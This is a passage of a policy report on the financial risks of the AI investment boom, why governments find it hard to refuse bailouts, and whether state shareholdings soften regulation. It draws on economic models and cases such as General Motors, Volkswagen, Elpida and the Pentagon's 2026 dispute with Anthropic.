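Creditors are already nervous. HSBC sold about $300 million of debt from Project Jupiter, an $18 billion data centre financing in New Mexico, for roughly 85 cents on the dollar, and the price of insuring against a default by Oracle reached a record. The research firm Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing and earn a 12% return. They could repay their lenders with much less revenue, since the estimate includes that return, but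 the figure gives some idea of how much growth investors are counting on.

Within a year, the IMF became more concerned about the financial risks of the AI boom. In October 2025 its then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said shareholders rather than lenders were paying for most of the boom, so a correction need not spread through the financial system, according to *IMF*, a Swedish news report by Realtid. By April 2026 the IMF was warning about circular financing but judged its impact on financial stability "modest currently". That July, losses on AI investments made with borrowed money forced the hedge fund Situational Awareness to sell holdings. In October the IMF said an AI correction could become systemic if it combined with other weaknesses, such as high government debt.

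In the IMF's scenario, a reversal of AI investment lowers world output by as much as 0.4% by 2028, or about half a trillion dollars a year. Most banks kept enough capital in its stress test of an AI slowdown and trouble in bond markets, but those that did not held 22% of global banking assets, up from 18% a year earlier, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* reports that the European Central Bank considers euro-area banks well placed to absorb a shock but sees more weakness among investment funds and other lenders.

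The Bank of England likewise found in November that stress in one market had so far spread little to others, but it thought the financing was making such spread more likely. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports an estimate that the largest cloud companies' financial exposure has passed $4 trillion, and says some private credit funds have become more selective about data centre deals. If stress did spread, lenders could stop financing both a troubled laboratory and the rivals that were supposed to replace it.

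Even in a general slump, some buyers would remain. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $9 billion more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than its operations brought in, but it finished the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities. It could afford a failed competitor's models and chips, though competition authorities might object. After the dot-com crash, new owners used the fibre-optic networks that bankrupt companies had built. Horowitz points out that AI chips lose value much faster than fibre, so leaving them idle for long would waste more.

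A collapse across the industry would put real pressure on governments, mainly to protect the financial system. IMF economists quoted in Mint's *AI, bond yields, cyber top IMF risks to global financial markets* warn that pension funds and insurers could be hit, because they have put more money into investments that are hard to sell and might all have to raise cash at once. A central bank can lend to sound banks and calm bond markets without saving OpenAI. High public debt would also make any rescue more expensive. Sacks's reply is therefore weakest in a general slump, but a government would then have reasons to act whether or not it owned shares in any firm.

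### Why a refusal to rescue is hard to keep

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described state-owned firms in socialist economies that expected the government to cover their losses and therefore paid little attention to profit. He called this the *soft budget constraint*. One common political explanation is that governments want to avoid unemployment. Maskin (1996) mentions the ideology of full employment as a possible reason the problem was so widespread in Eastern Europe.

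Dewatripont and Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that a lender with no political motive can also end up putting more money into a bad project. In their model, a good project needs one round of funding and a bad one needs two. The managers know which kind they have, but the lender finds out only after providing the first round.

Suppose a state pays $10 billion to build a chip plant. If the project goes well, that money completes a plant worth $14 billion. If it goes badly, the plant is half-built and worthless, but another $10 billion would turn it into a finished plant worth $13 billion.

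| | Good project | Bad project, abandoned | Bad project, rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| State spends | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Plant is worth | $14 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| State's net result | +$4 billion | −$10 billion | −$7 billion |

Paying $20 billion for a plant worth $13 billion is a bad investment. But once the state has spent the first $10 billion and cannot get it back, it can pay another $10 billion and get a plant worth $13 billion. A rational state would do so, because that reduces its final loss from $10 billion to $7 billion.

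The larger cost comes from the companies that the prospect of a rescue attracts. Managers gain a salary and a reputation from finishing even a bad project, but if it stops halfway they end up worse off than if they had never started. Managers with bad projects therefore apply only if they expect a rescue. With seven good projects and three bad ones, the state gains $28 billion and loses $21 billion, for a net gain of $7 billion. If it could convince everyone that it would refuse a second payment, only managers with good projects would apply, and it would keep all $28 billion.

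A lender with plenty of money can't believably threaten to refuse more funding, because everyone can see when finishing a project would return more than it costs. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that spreading capital among several lenders makes the threat believable. If the first bank has no money left, it has to bring in a second, which can't see how well the first has supervised the project. The first bank must also share any gain with the second, so it supervises less and the finished plant is worth less. If the plant's value falls from $13 billion to $9 billion, nobody will pay $10 billion to finish it, so managers who expect this don't seek funding for bad projects.

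The same small lenders will also refuse to keep funding slow projects that would eventually be very profitable, so capable managers choose quick projects with smaller returns. This drawback matters particularly for chip plants. A government that finances a chip industry because it thinks private investors are too impatient may be right, but it also removes the main reason for firms to believe that those investors would refuse them more money.

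Dewatripont and Maskin add that the problem gets worse if the central lender cares about society's gains as well as profit. In the example, a government that valued the plant's jobs at $3 billion would finish the plant even if it were otherwise worth only $8 billion, at which point a profit-seeking lender would abandon it.

The model is an imperfect guide to AI companies. In the model, a rescue is profitable only because the second payment produces something worth more than the payment itself. More spending on a data centre that has lost its customers might produce nothing useful, in which case a purely financial lender would stop. OpenAI's partners have also borrowed from many private lenders, who resemble the scattered banks in the model more than a single state bank.

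### What official denials are worth

Sacks said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI, which was easy to say while the companies were healthy. The same was true of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statements the following autumn. On 22 September 2026 he told the House Financial Services Committee that Congress should not give AI labs "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He was objecting to exemptions from lawsuits, which would make other people pay for harm that AI systems cause. A government could refuse those exemptions and still rescue a company that ran out of cash.

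*The credit cracks are spreading from empty offices to the AI boom* (Mark, 2026) reported the next day that Bessent had also said AI would not get a bailout. This is a blog post, which is weak evidence that a Treasury secretary made such a promise, and FedScoop's account of the hearing quotes him on liability rather than on rescues. A month later, Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). If he believed that, ruling out a rescue would have been easy, because he did not expect to have to decide whether to offer one.

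November's events at Nvidia are better evidence of how the administration behaves under pressure. When AI shares fell after Jensen Huang's resignation, officials spent a weekend getting him reinstated. Pentagon officials discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board, according to a Washington Post report that Horowitz cites. This was not a bailout, since officials spent no public money, and Nvidia was very profitable throughout. But an administration that acts within two weeks to steady one company's leadership may be reluctant to let a major laboratory go bankrupt.

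A rescue would also be politically damaging. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that the Obama administration suffered because voters thought it had saved the bankers and left everyone else to cope. They want Democrats to refuse the AI industry a similar rescue. Horowitz, from the right, recalls that the 2008 bailouts helped create the Tea Party movement. A large appropriation for OpenAI's creditors would be hard to pass, because activists in both parties are hostile and a Democratic Congress takes office in January 2027. The administration could much more easily give quieter help, such as a contract or a postponed debt, so its denials of a bailout are most believable for large sums that need a vote in Congress.

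### Looser rules as a covert bailout

Some critics think less visible government help has already begun. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer count faster permits, lighter financial rules and limits on liability as parts of a "covert" bailout. They write that in the summer of 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt some data centre debt from important requirements. On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, seven weeks after Bessent told Congress that liability was the best safeguard. The two positions are hard to reconcile, although the White House proposal covers only one type of incident and Bessent was opposing a general exemption.

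"Bailout" is a loose word for most of this government support, since many of the firms receiving it are not in trouble. A more useful test is whether anyone besides the company and its investors will have to pay if it fails. Faster permits do not meet that test, because a bankrupt builder's own investors would still take the loss.

The critics have a much better case on electricity. The permitting bill the Senate passed in November requires utilities to obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover the cost of power lines and other equipment for a data centre from its owner or operator, but it does not make developers pay in advance. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer object that the legal owner is often a shell company with few assets of its own.

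Suppose a utility with two million customers spends $1 billion on connections for a data centre owned by a shell company. If the shell company fails and its assurances are worthless, the utility may recover the money from its other customers, at about $500 each. Households would then be acting much like guarantors of a loan, at no cost to the federal budget. Whether this happens will depend on which assurances state regulators accept as "reasonable". Customers would be protected if regulators required a cash deposit or a guarantee from a rich parent company instead of accepting the shell company's promise.

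The exemption for data centre debt transfers the risk less directly. Investors who buy the debt choose to take the risk and earn interest for it. But looser rules may spread the debt among more funds, including pension funds, and a government finds it harder to ignore losses that affect millions of voters. None of these measures requires the government to own a share in any AI company.

### Whether the tie itself brings a rescue

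How much a government would gain from rescuing a company depends on whether it has guaranteed the company's debt or owns shares in it. In the earlier example of a $10 billion chip plant, the failed plant sells for $3 billion. Suppose timely help would raise its value to $5 billion. A state that had guaranteed a $5 billion loan would gain the full $2 billion, because it would no longer have to cover that shortfall. A state with a 10% stake in a debt-free company would gain only $0.2 billion. If the help cost $1.5 billion, it would make financial sense only for the guarantor.

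The US government's stake in Intel likewise gives it little financial reason to rescue the company. Because it owns about 8% of Intel, it would recover about eight cents of each dollar that a rescue added to the company's value. Its main reasons would be to preserve the factories and avoid the embarrassment of a failure. That embarrassment grows with the publicity a deal receives, which may have little to do with the deal's size.

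The case of the solar-panel maker Solyndra shows that a government can be tempted to rescue a firm it has backed, but won't always do so. The Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the company in 2009. When Solyndra ran short of cash in early 2011, the department agreed that investors who put in another $75 million would be repaid before taxpayers. The reasoning fits Dewatripont and Maskin's account, since the money already lent was lost unless the company survived. Solyndra closed a few months later anyway, and the government did not rescue it again.

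Broader evidence suggests that politically connected companies get more help. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) compared 450 connected companies in 35 countries with similar unconnected ones. It counted a company as connected if a senior politician, or someone close to one, was a top officer or controlled at least 10% of its votes. Between 1997 and 2002, governments bailed out 11.3% of the connected companies and 4.4% of the others. Among the companies bailed out, the connected ones performed worse than the others, both at the time of the bailout and afterwards, which makes it less likely that governments were choosing the better businesses.

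Those figures cannot prove that connections caused the rescues. Companies that expect trouble may look for powerful friends, and politicians may be drawn to companies that a government would save anyway. The study also measured personal ties rather than government shareholdings, so its findings are more relevant to a friendship like the one between Trump and Huang than to the Commerce Department's shares in Intel.

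*Government Ownership and the Cost of Debt* (Borisova, Fotak, Holland and Megginson, 2015) examined how state ownership affected what companies in 43 countries paid to borrow between 1991 and 2010. Outside financial crises, companies with government shareholders generally paid more than similar companies without them, apparently because lenders feared that politicians would push those companies into bad investments. During crises, companies with government shareholders paid less. The most likely explanation is that lenders valued an implicit government guarantee more when they thought they might need it.

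This is the best general evidence that a shareholding has an effect of its own, and it also undercuts the idea that a stake always works as a subsidy. However, it records lenders' expectations, which can be wrong, as those of Unigroup's lenders were. A government may also have chosen to own the companies it considered too important to lose, in which case lenders would have been responding to the companies' importance rather than to the shareholding.

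Current prices give little sign that lenders expect Washington to save every AI company. In November 2026, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost 13.14% a year, and some of its bonds yielded almost 18%. If bondholders would recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default, a standard assumption, that insurance price implies a chance of default of up to about one in five each year. Nobody would pay that much to insure debt they thought the government backed. But the federal government owns no stake in CoreWeave, so these prices can't be used to judge how such a stake would affect the company.

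Memory chips are a closer comparison, because governments in Japan and South Korea faced the same decision in the same industry. Elpida was Japan's last large maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. In 2009 the state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought ¥30 billion of its preferred shares under a scheme to help companies through the financial crisis. Memory prices then fell and the yen rose. By early 2012 Elpida needed to refinance its debts, but failed to agree on further support with the economy ministry, the development bank and its other lenders. It filed for bankruptcy that February, owing about ¥448 billion.

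Elpida's shareholders got nothing. Micron, an American competitor, bought the company for about ¥200 billion in a deal completed in 2013, and kept its main factory, in Hiroshima, open. Japan lost money and its last domestically owned DRAM maker, but it kept the plant and many of the engineers.

South Korea rescued the chipmaker Hynix in 2001 and 2002. The state owned or controlled several of Hynix's lenders, which it had taken over after the 1997 Asian financial crisis. The banks lent Hynix more money and exchanged debt for shares. Micron offered to buy Hynix's memory business in 2002, but Hynix's board refused. The United States decided that the rescue was an unfair subsidy and put duties of about 44% on the company's chips. Hynix survived and, now called SK Hynix, has become a leading supplier of the memory used in AI chips.

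| Company | Public money in it before the crisis | What the government did | What happened to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hynix, 2001–02 | Loans from state-controlled banks | The banks supported a rescue | Continued under the same company |
| General Motors, 2008–09 | No ownership stake | Put in about $50 billion and lost about $11 billion | Continued in a reorganised company |
| Solyndra, 2011 | A $535 million guaranteed loan | Eased the loan terms, then let it fail | Ended |
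| Elpida, 2012 | ¥30 billion of shares, plus loans | Let it go bankrupt | Continued under Micron |

These are well-known cases rather than a fair sample, so they can't show how often government ties lead to rescues. They do show that a government can let a company fail even after putting public money into it. General Motors had no federal shareholder, but it employed a huge workforce during a deep recession. Solyndra had many competitors making cheaper solar panels. Elpida had a foreign buyer that would keep the factory open, and once Japan could accept that buyer, saving the shareholders would have achieved little.

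Letting Elpida fail still had a public cost. Japan has since promised Micron more than ¥200 billion in subsidies to expand production in Hiroshima, several times what the development bank had invested in Elpida. Hynix's later success is weak evidence that Japan should have paid for a rescue, because nobody in 2012 could have known how valuable memory for AI would become, and an independent Elpida might have failed again.

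Japan may also have let Elpida go bankrupt so calmly because the public stake was relatively small. The government planned about ¥2.9 trillion of support for Rapidus, almost a hundred times the development bank's shareholding in Elpida, and politicians have spent years promoting Rapidus as the return of Japanese chipmaking. If Rapidus runs out of money with its plant nearly finished, the government will face the choice in Dewatripont and Maskin's model of whether to refinance an unfinished project. Refusing would be much harder than it was in 2012, because the government's own guarantees and reputation would be at risk and there is no obvious Japanese buyer.

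## Whether governments regulate firms they own less strictly

If Japan's government believed it could not let the chipmaker Rapidus fail, its inspectors might hesitate to close the plant over a chemical leak. Governments have both owned and regulated companies in other industries for decades, and researchers have checked whether those companies break more rules and pay fewer penalties than other companies.

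### Why ownership might change enforcement

Suppose a state owns 10% of a carmaker and its safety regulator orders a recall that costs the company $1 billion. Ignoring tax, the state's shares lose about $100 million. If the regulator instead fines the company $1 billion, the shares lose the same amount but the treasury collects the fine, so the state gains $900 million overall. A part-owner therefore has a financial reason to avoid ordering recalls, delays and closures, but no such reason to avoid imposing fines. If the state owns the whole company, a fine only moves public money from one account to another.

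Regulators do not own the shares, so this incentive affects them only if ministers or senior officials pass it on. As with rescues, embarrassment may matter more, because officials who have praised an investment look foolish if the company turns out to sell something dangerous.

A company with a state shareholder may also have better access to officials. *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on China's local state-owned coal mines, which often learned of inspections in advance and suspended production to hide safety violations. Access can also let a company appeal to politicians who can overrule the regulator. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) recalls that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, repeatedly lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered species, then got Congress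 to exempt the dam from the law.

Finally, one agency may both support an industry and police it. The US Commerce Department, for example, holds the Intel shares and houses the government's AI testing body.

State ownership could also make a company safer. A state with enough votes can appoint directors who insist that the company follow the rules, and those directors can see internal reports that an outside inspector would have to demand. A state may also care less about profit than private shareholders, and so accept the cost of a safer product.

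| Mechanism | Expected effect | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Share value | Weaker enforcement | Leniency grows with the stake and ends when the state sells |
| Embarrassment | Weaker enforcement | Leniency depends on how publicly officials backed the company |
| Access | Weaker enforcement | State firms escape penalties that similar private firms pay |
| One agency with both roles | Weaker enforcement | Leniency even where the state owns no shares |
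| Votes and directors | Better compliance | Improvement only where the state's stake is large enough to control the company |
| Inside information | Better compliance | State firms find and report problems earlier |
| Less need for profit | Better compliance | State firms spend more on safety when it does not pay |

These predictions are hard to test with official records. A lenient regulator may inspect a state-owned company less often and so record fewer violations, which makes the company look safer than it is. The most useful studies measure violations independently of the regulator, or compare the penalties that state-owned and private violators receive.

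### Public power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro studied two American laws, comparing public and private facilities that do the same work. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. They adjusted for features such as size, past violations and local poverty, because public hospitals, for example, may serve poorer areas.

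| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking air rules | 9% more likely |
| The same, for high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
| Monitoring and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
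| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

Some of these percentages represent small absolute differences. The 9% and 20% increases in air violations are each about one percentage point, because most facilities complied. The extra health violations amount to about one a year for every 50 water utilities. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air study to all large polluters, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities were too dissimilar to compare.

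The evidence that public facilities break more rules is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them more leniently. *Environmental Regulation*, a summary for policymakers (Teodoro and Konisky 2015), lists all three enforcement gaps as findings, but only the gap in fines is statistically significant. That gap is substantial, at about five percentage points.

They attribute the extra violations to political constraints and weak penalties much more than to governments protecting an investment. A city that needs a new water filter must persuade politicians and voters to accept higher bills, while a private utility can usually pass the cost on more easily. Regulators also have weaker threats against a public body, because the people they are supposed to protect end up paying the fine and nobody can close a town's only water supply.

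The owner and the regulator were also usually different governments. Local authorities owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities, but federal and state agencies enforced the rules. Fining a city's power plant cost the federal government nothing, so the gap in fines is better evidence of political sympathy for public bodies than of a government protecting the value of its own property.

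Research on another law, the Clean Water Act, gives a more mixed picture. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises a study of 2,515 large facilities in six states by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson. Municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, but regulators took action against them more often. Other government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, received less attention from regulators than private ones and broke the limits less. After an enforcement action, government facilities committed fewer violations, while private facilities showed no clear improvement.

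Public ownership thus does not make American regulators lenient in general. Konisky warned against treating his results as a simple case for privatisation, which he said can bring its own problems, such as less accountability (Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015)).

### State-owned polluters in China

In China the owner and the regulator can belong to the same government, which makes the conflict more direct. Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003), in *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation*, studied factories in Zhenjiang, an industrial city on the Yangtze, from 1993 to 1997. A national formula set the charge for water pollution, but the city's environmental bureau had to collect it, often by bargaining. The researchers compared what each factory paid with what it owed under the formula.

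On average, factories paid about 96% of the charge. State-owned factories paid a share 6 to 7 percentage points lower than similar private ones. This is good evidence of lenient collection, because it compares payment with a fixed bill and does not rely on the bureau to decide who had broken the rules. But collectively owned factories paid an even lower share, 8 to 12 points below private ones, so local connections may have mattered more than formal state ownership.

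In *Political Connections and Industrial Pollution* (2016), Maung, Wilson and Tang found that unlisted Chinese firms with some state ownership paid lower pollution charges, particularly in less developed provinces. They think those provinces make concessions to attract industry and jobs. If so, a province might offer similar concessions to a large private employer. Lin and colleagues also cite *Player and Referee Roles Held Jointly* (2010), which found that Chinese companies with more state ownership received fewer penalties for financial fraud.

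The largest state companies can outrank their regulators. Eaton and Kostka (2017), in *Central Protectionism in China*, collected 2,370 reported environmental violations between 2004 and 2016 by companies owned by the central government. Six electricity and oil companies committed 62% of them. In 2010 the heads of 54 of these roughly 120 companies held the rank of full minister, higher than the local officials who were supposed to inspect their plants. Officials in one district of Shanxi province appealed without success to the city, the province and a power company's headquarters in Beijing for help with two wasteful power stations. They also feared that the company would cut off the district's electricity if they pushed too hard.

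Eaton and Kostka did not compare these companies with private ones, so their count can't show that state companies pollute more for their size. But it helps explain why enforcement is difficult when a company has more political power than the agency regulating it.

Other research finds that state companies comply more when the government makes something a priority. *State ownership and cost‐effectiveness of environmental policies* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that state companies cut emissions more than private firms did in response to government anti-pollution mandates. State companies mostly installed cleaner equipment, while private firms mostly reduced production. Cutting a little more pollution cost private firms over nine times as much as it cost state companies. State companies may have had cheaper ways to cut because they had done less before, so their larger reductions don't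 necessarily mean they were more public-spirited.

These findings are consistent with each other if state ownership makes a company more responsive to orders from national leaders but less deterred by local inspectors. A safety rule would then work well on a state company if national leaders cared about it, and badly if they left it to a junior agency.

### What a 5% or 10% stake might do

Most of this research concerns companies that the state owns outright or controls. The government stakes that American officials have taken or discussed in chip and AI companies are mostly much smaller. The best evidence on small stakes comes from Lin and colleagues' study of how Chinese app developers responded to the country's Cybersecurity Law.

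The researchers used monthly security tests of 6,211 popular apps in 2016 and 2017. A private testing company checked each version for the same 120 kinds of security flaw, so the results did not depend on how hard regulators looked. They also traced state money through layers of shareholders to calculate how much of each developer the state owned. They then compared how the number of flaws changed after lawmakers gave the law preliminary approval in June 2016.

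Apps from developers with majority state ownership improved by about 1.7 flaws more than those from private developers. The average app had 25.6 flaws. Apps from developers with a smaller state holding did worse than private ones by about 0.7 flaws, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a curve fitted to the data, compliance got worse as state ownership rose from zero to about 40%, and then got better.

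On that curve, a 5% state holding is associated with about half a flaw more than private ownership, and a 10% holding with about one more. One flaw is about 4% of the average number of flaws. The exact shape of the curve is very uncertain. The estimated turning point is 42.5% state ownership, but its margin of error covers every level from 0% to 100%.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a small state holding gives a company some protection from regulators without giving the state control over it. The state cannot appoint the company's managers, but inspectors may still hesitate to punish them. Majority-owned developers improved only when they were a few layers of ownership away from a government body, which supports the idea that control was responsible for the improvement. The protection is harder to confirm because the study measured flaws in apps, not how inspectors behaved.

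The ownership pattern also disappeared for the most dangerous flaws. Developers seem to have treated these flaws the same way regardless of who owned the company, probably because a serious breach could shut down their business. If the same holds elsewhere, a small state stake would weaken routine compliance more than it would lead a company to ignore an obvious risk of disaster.

Lin and colleagues mention the Intel stake as a similar case and argue that their explanation does not depend on China's political system. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because Washington's largely passive stake gives it very little of the control that made majority-owned developers improve. But American companies and their competitors can sue a regulator, and journalists can investigate it, which should make quiet favours riskier. The American stakes are also more public than many of the indirect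 holdings in the Chinese data, so officials have more reason to fear embarrassment.

The American results on public utilities apply less well to a company like Intel. Konisky and Teodoro think many public utilities commit violations because they need voters' support to raise money, but Intel can raise prices or sell shares without asking voters. A regulator could hardly threaten to close Intel, as with a town's only water utility, but that would be true even if the government sold all its shares.

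### General Motors and the ignition switch

The US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors in July 2009 as part of its rescue. It reduced its stake to about a third through a public share sale in November 2010 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. This could shut off the engine and disable the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles, and the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* links the defect to more than 110 deaths.

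The timing of the US safety regulator's decision not to investigate stalling GM cars looks bad. When the government took its stake in GM, an industry economist predicted that officials would favour GM and Chrysler despite promising to sell their shares soon (Diem, 2009, *Analyst Predicts U.S. Policy Makers Will Favor GM, Chrysler*). In 2010, while the government owned most of GM, Congressman Barney Frank asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about Chevrolet Cobalts that had stalled unexpectedly. NHTSA replied that it had "insufficient evidence" to open an investigation, according to *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (The Fiscal Times, 2014).

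But NHTSA had missed the problem before the government owned any shares. It first considered air bag failures in GM cars as a possible safety issue in 2007 (Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*). By then it had information that the switch had contributed to fatal crashes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*, yet it decided not to investigate.

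The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General blamed poor data analysis, badly trained staff and a failure to use the regulator's powers over carmakers. It later told the Senate that investigators concentrated on the problems most likely to end in a recall. These weaknesses would have helped any carmaker with a hard-to-diagnose defect. GM had also known about switch problems since 2001, according to Reason's *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think*, and did not tell the regulator what its engineers knew.

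Ownership therefore can't explain the original failure. It might explain why NHTSA did not reconsider as more people died, but nobody has produced an order or message showing that officials protected GM to preserve the value of the government's shares. A lawsuit could also explain the timing of the recall. In 2013 lawyers for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt showed that GM had changed the switch years earlier without changing its part number, which had hidden the cause of the crashes.

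The case also weakens the hope that a state owner will use inside information to make a company safer. The defect remained hidden from the public for all 16 months that the Treasury held a majority of GM's votes. The Treasury had helped choose GM's directors but had promised to stay out of daily management.

Toyota, GM's competitor, seemed to get rougher treatment. In 2010 Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood called the company "a little safety deaf" after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, and NHTSA fined it $16.4 million, then a record. Brookings' *Capture by Main Street* observed at the time that the government had a credibility problem in criticising Toyota while owning GM. The Truth About Cars' *Poll* reports that 48% of respondents saw a conflict of interest in the government regulating GM's competitors, although only 25% thought officials were criticising Toyota to help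 GM.

But NHTSA had earlier been lenient with Toyota too. It had investigated the company's runaway cars eight times and ordered only two small recalls, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. The agency became tougher after a crash near San Diego killed four people in August 2009. The crash was widely reported, and it seems a better explanation for the change than a plan to help GM. Steinzor (2015) discusses the Toyota and GM failures alongside a third at Takata, which, like Toyota, had no government stake. Takata's air bags could fire metal fragments at drivers.

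Critics also compare GM's $900 million settlement of a criminal case in September 2015 with Toyota's $1.2 billion settlement of a similar case in March 2014. Both settlements came after the Treasury had sold its GM shares, so the difference is poor evidence that the government was protecting an investment.

The evidence that NHTSA was biased comes from a few well-known defects. A better test would compare how many complaints it took for NHTSA to investigate GM, Toyota and Ford before, during and after the government's ownership of GM.

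### Volkswagen and Lower Saxony

A smaller government stake did not prevent a scandal at Volkswagen. Lower Saxony, the German state where the company is based, owns almost 12% of its capital and holds 20% of the votes. A special law allows the state to block major decisions, and two members of its government sit on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

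Nobody has shown that the state's two board members knew of the fraud, but their seats did not help them discover it. The scandal also showed how close a government can become to a company it partly owns. In October 2015 the state's premier, Stephan Weil, sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the scandal and accepted some of the company's changes. Weil said he wanted to check the facts and avoid causing the company legal problems in the United States. Even if that was his only reason, a premier without a seat on the company's board would have had less cause to worry about its legal position.

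A German federal agency, not Lower Saxony, decided whether the cars met emissions rules, and the federal government had sold its Volkswagen shares in 1988. In December 2016 the European Commission began proceedings against Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg for failing to penalise the company. None of those national governments was a shareholder. Germany and Spain had Volkswagen factories to protect. European carmakers could also choose which country's regulator approved a model, so a strict regulator risked losing their business.

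Prosecutors in Lower Saxony did eventually fine Volkswagen €1 billion, in June 2018, and the money went into the state's budget. Through its shares, the state bore about €120 million of the fine, for a net gain of about €880 million. By then the United States had already made Volkswagen pay far more, so the fine is weak evidence that the state would have acted first.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

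An agency can have a conflict of interest without owning any part of the companies it regulates. In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to make sure those plants were safe. The commission earned nothing from the utilities' profits, but its leaders wanted the new industry to grow, and alarming the public about safety would have slowed that growth.

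In 1964 and 1965 experts working for the commission updated an earlier estimate of the damage that a severe reactor accident could cause. They found that the damage could be much worse, partly because newer reactors were larger. The commission released the documents only in 1973, under pressure from critics. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, some of the government's own reactor experts questioned whether the systems would work as well as the commission assumed.

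In 1974 Congress voted to split the commission, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of its predecessor's attitude of promoting the industry still influenced the new regulator.

The government also had a financial reason to be strict. Under a 1957 law, it had promised to cover up to $500 million of the damages from a nuclear accident beyond what private insurers would pay. It therefore stood to lose money from an accident, whereas a shareholder in a utility would have gained from faster construction. The Atomic Energy Commission still kept the accident estimates to itself, apparently because its leaders cared more about its duty to build up the industry than about a payout the government might never have to make.

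## What has happened to AI safety rules where states hold a financial interest

As of early December 2026, the US federal government owned no part of any leading AI laboratory, and none of the federal holdings that CBS News names is one. Researchers therefore cannot use the United States to test whether owning part of a laboratory makes a government regulate it more gently. They have no partly government-owned laboratories to compare with similar ones, and no laboratory whose treatment they can compare before and after the government bought shares.

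The American record is still useful as a baseline. If officials refused to make binding safety rules while the government held no stakes in the laboratories, a shareholding isn't needed to explain the refusal, though one might have made them more reluctant. The baseline is imperfect because the government owns Intel shares, which gain from spending on data centres. Officials also spent much of 2026 discussing stakes in the laboratories, so they may already have been thinking like future shareholders.

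### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

President Trump opposed AI regulation before his administration bought any shares in chip firms. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he cancelled a requirement for AI companies to give the government their safety test results (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The Intel deal came seven months later. In December 2025 he signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes as part of the same policy.

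The administration's first major action against an AI laboratory in 2026 arose from a contract dispute. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both men gave these orders on social media without citing any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, 2026).

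Hegseth issued a formal decision on 3 March, and the Pentagon then barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a district judge in California cancelled one of the two designations because the law behind it covers sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier enforcing its contract. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read a different law more broadly, holding that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive.

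The government was using its power as a customer, not regulating safety, when it punished Anthropic for limits the company had set itself. A federal shareholding might have given officials another way to press the company, but they didn't need one.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

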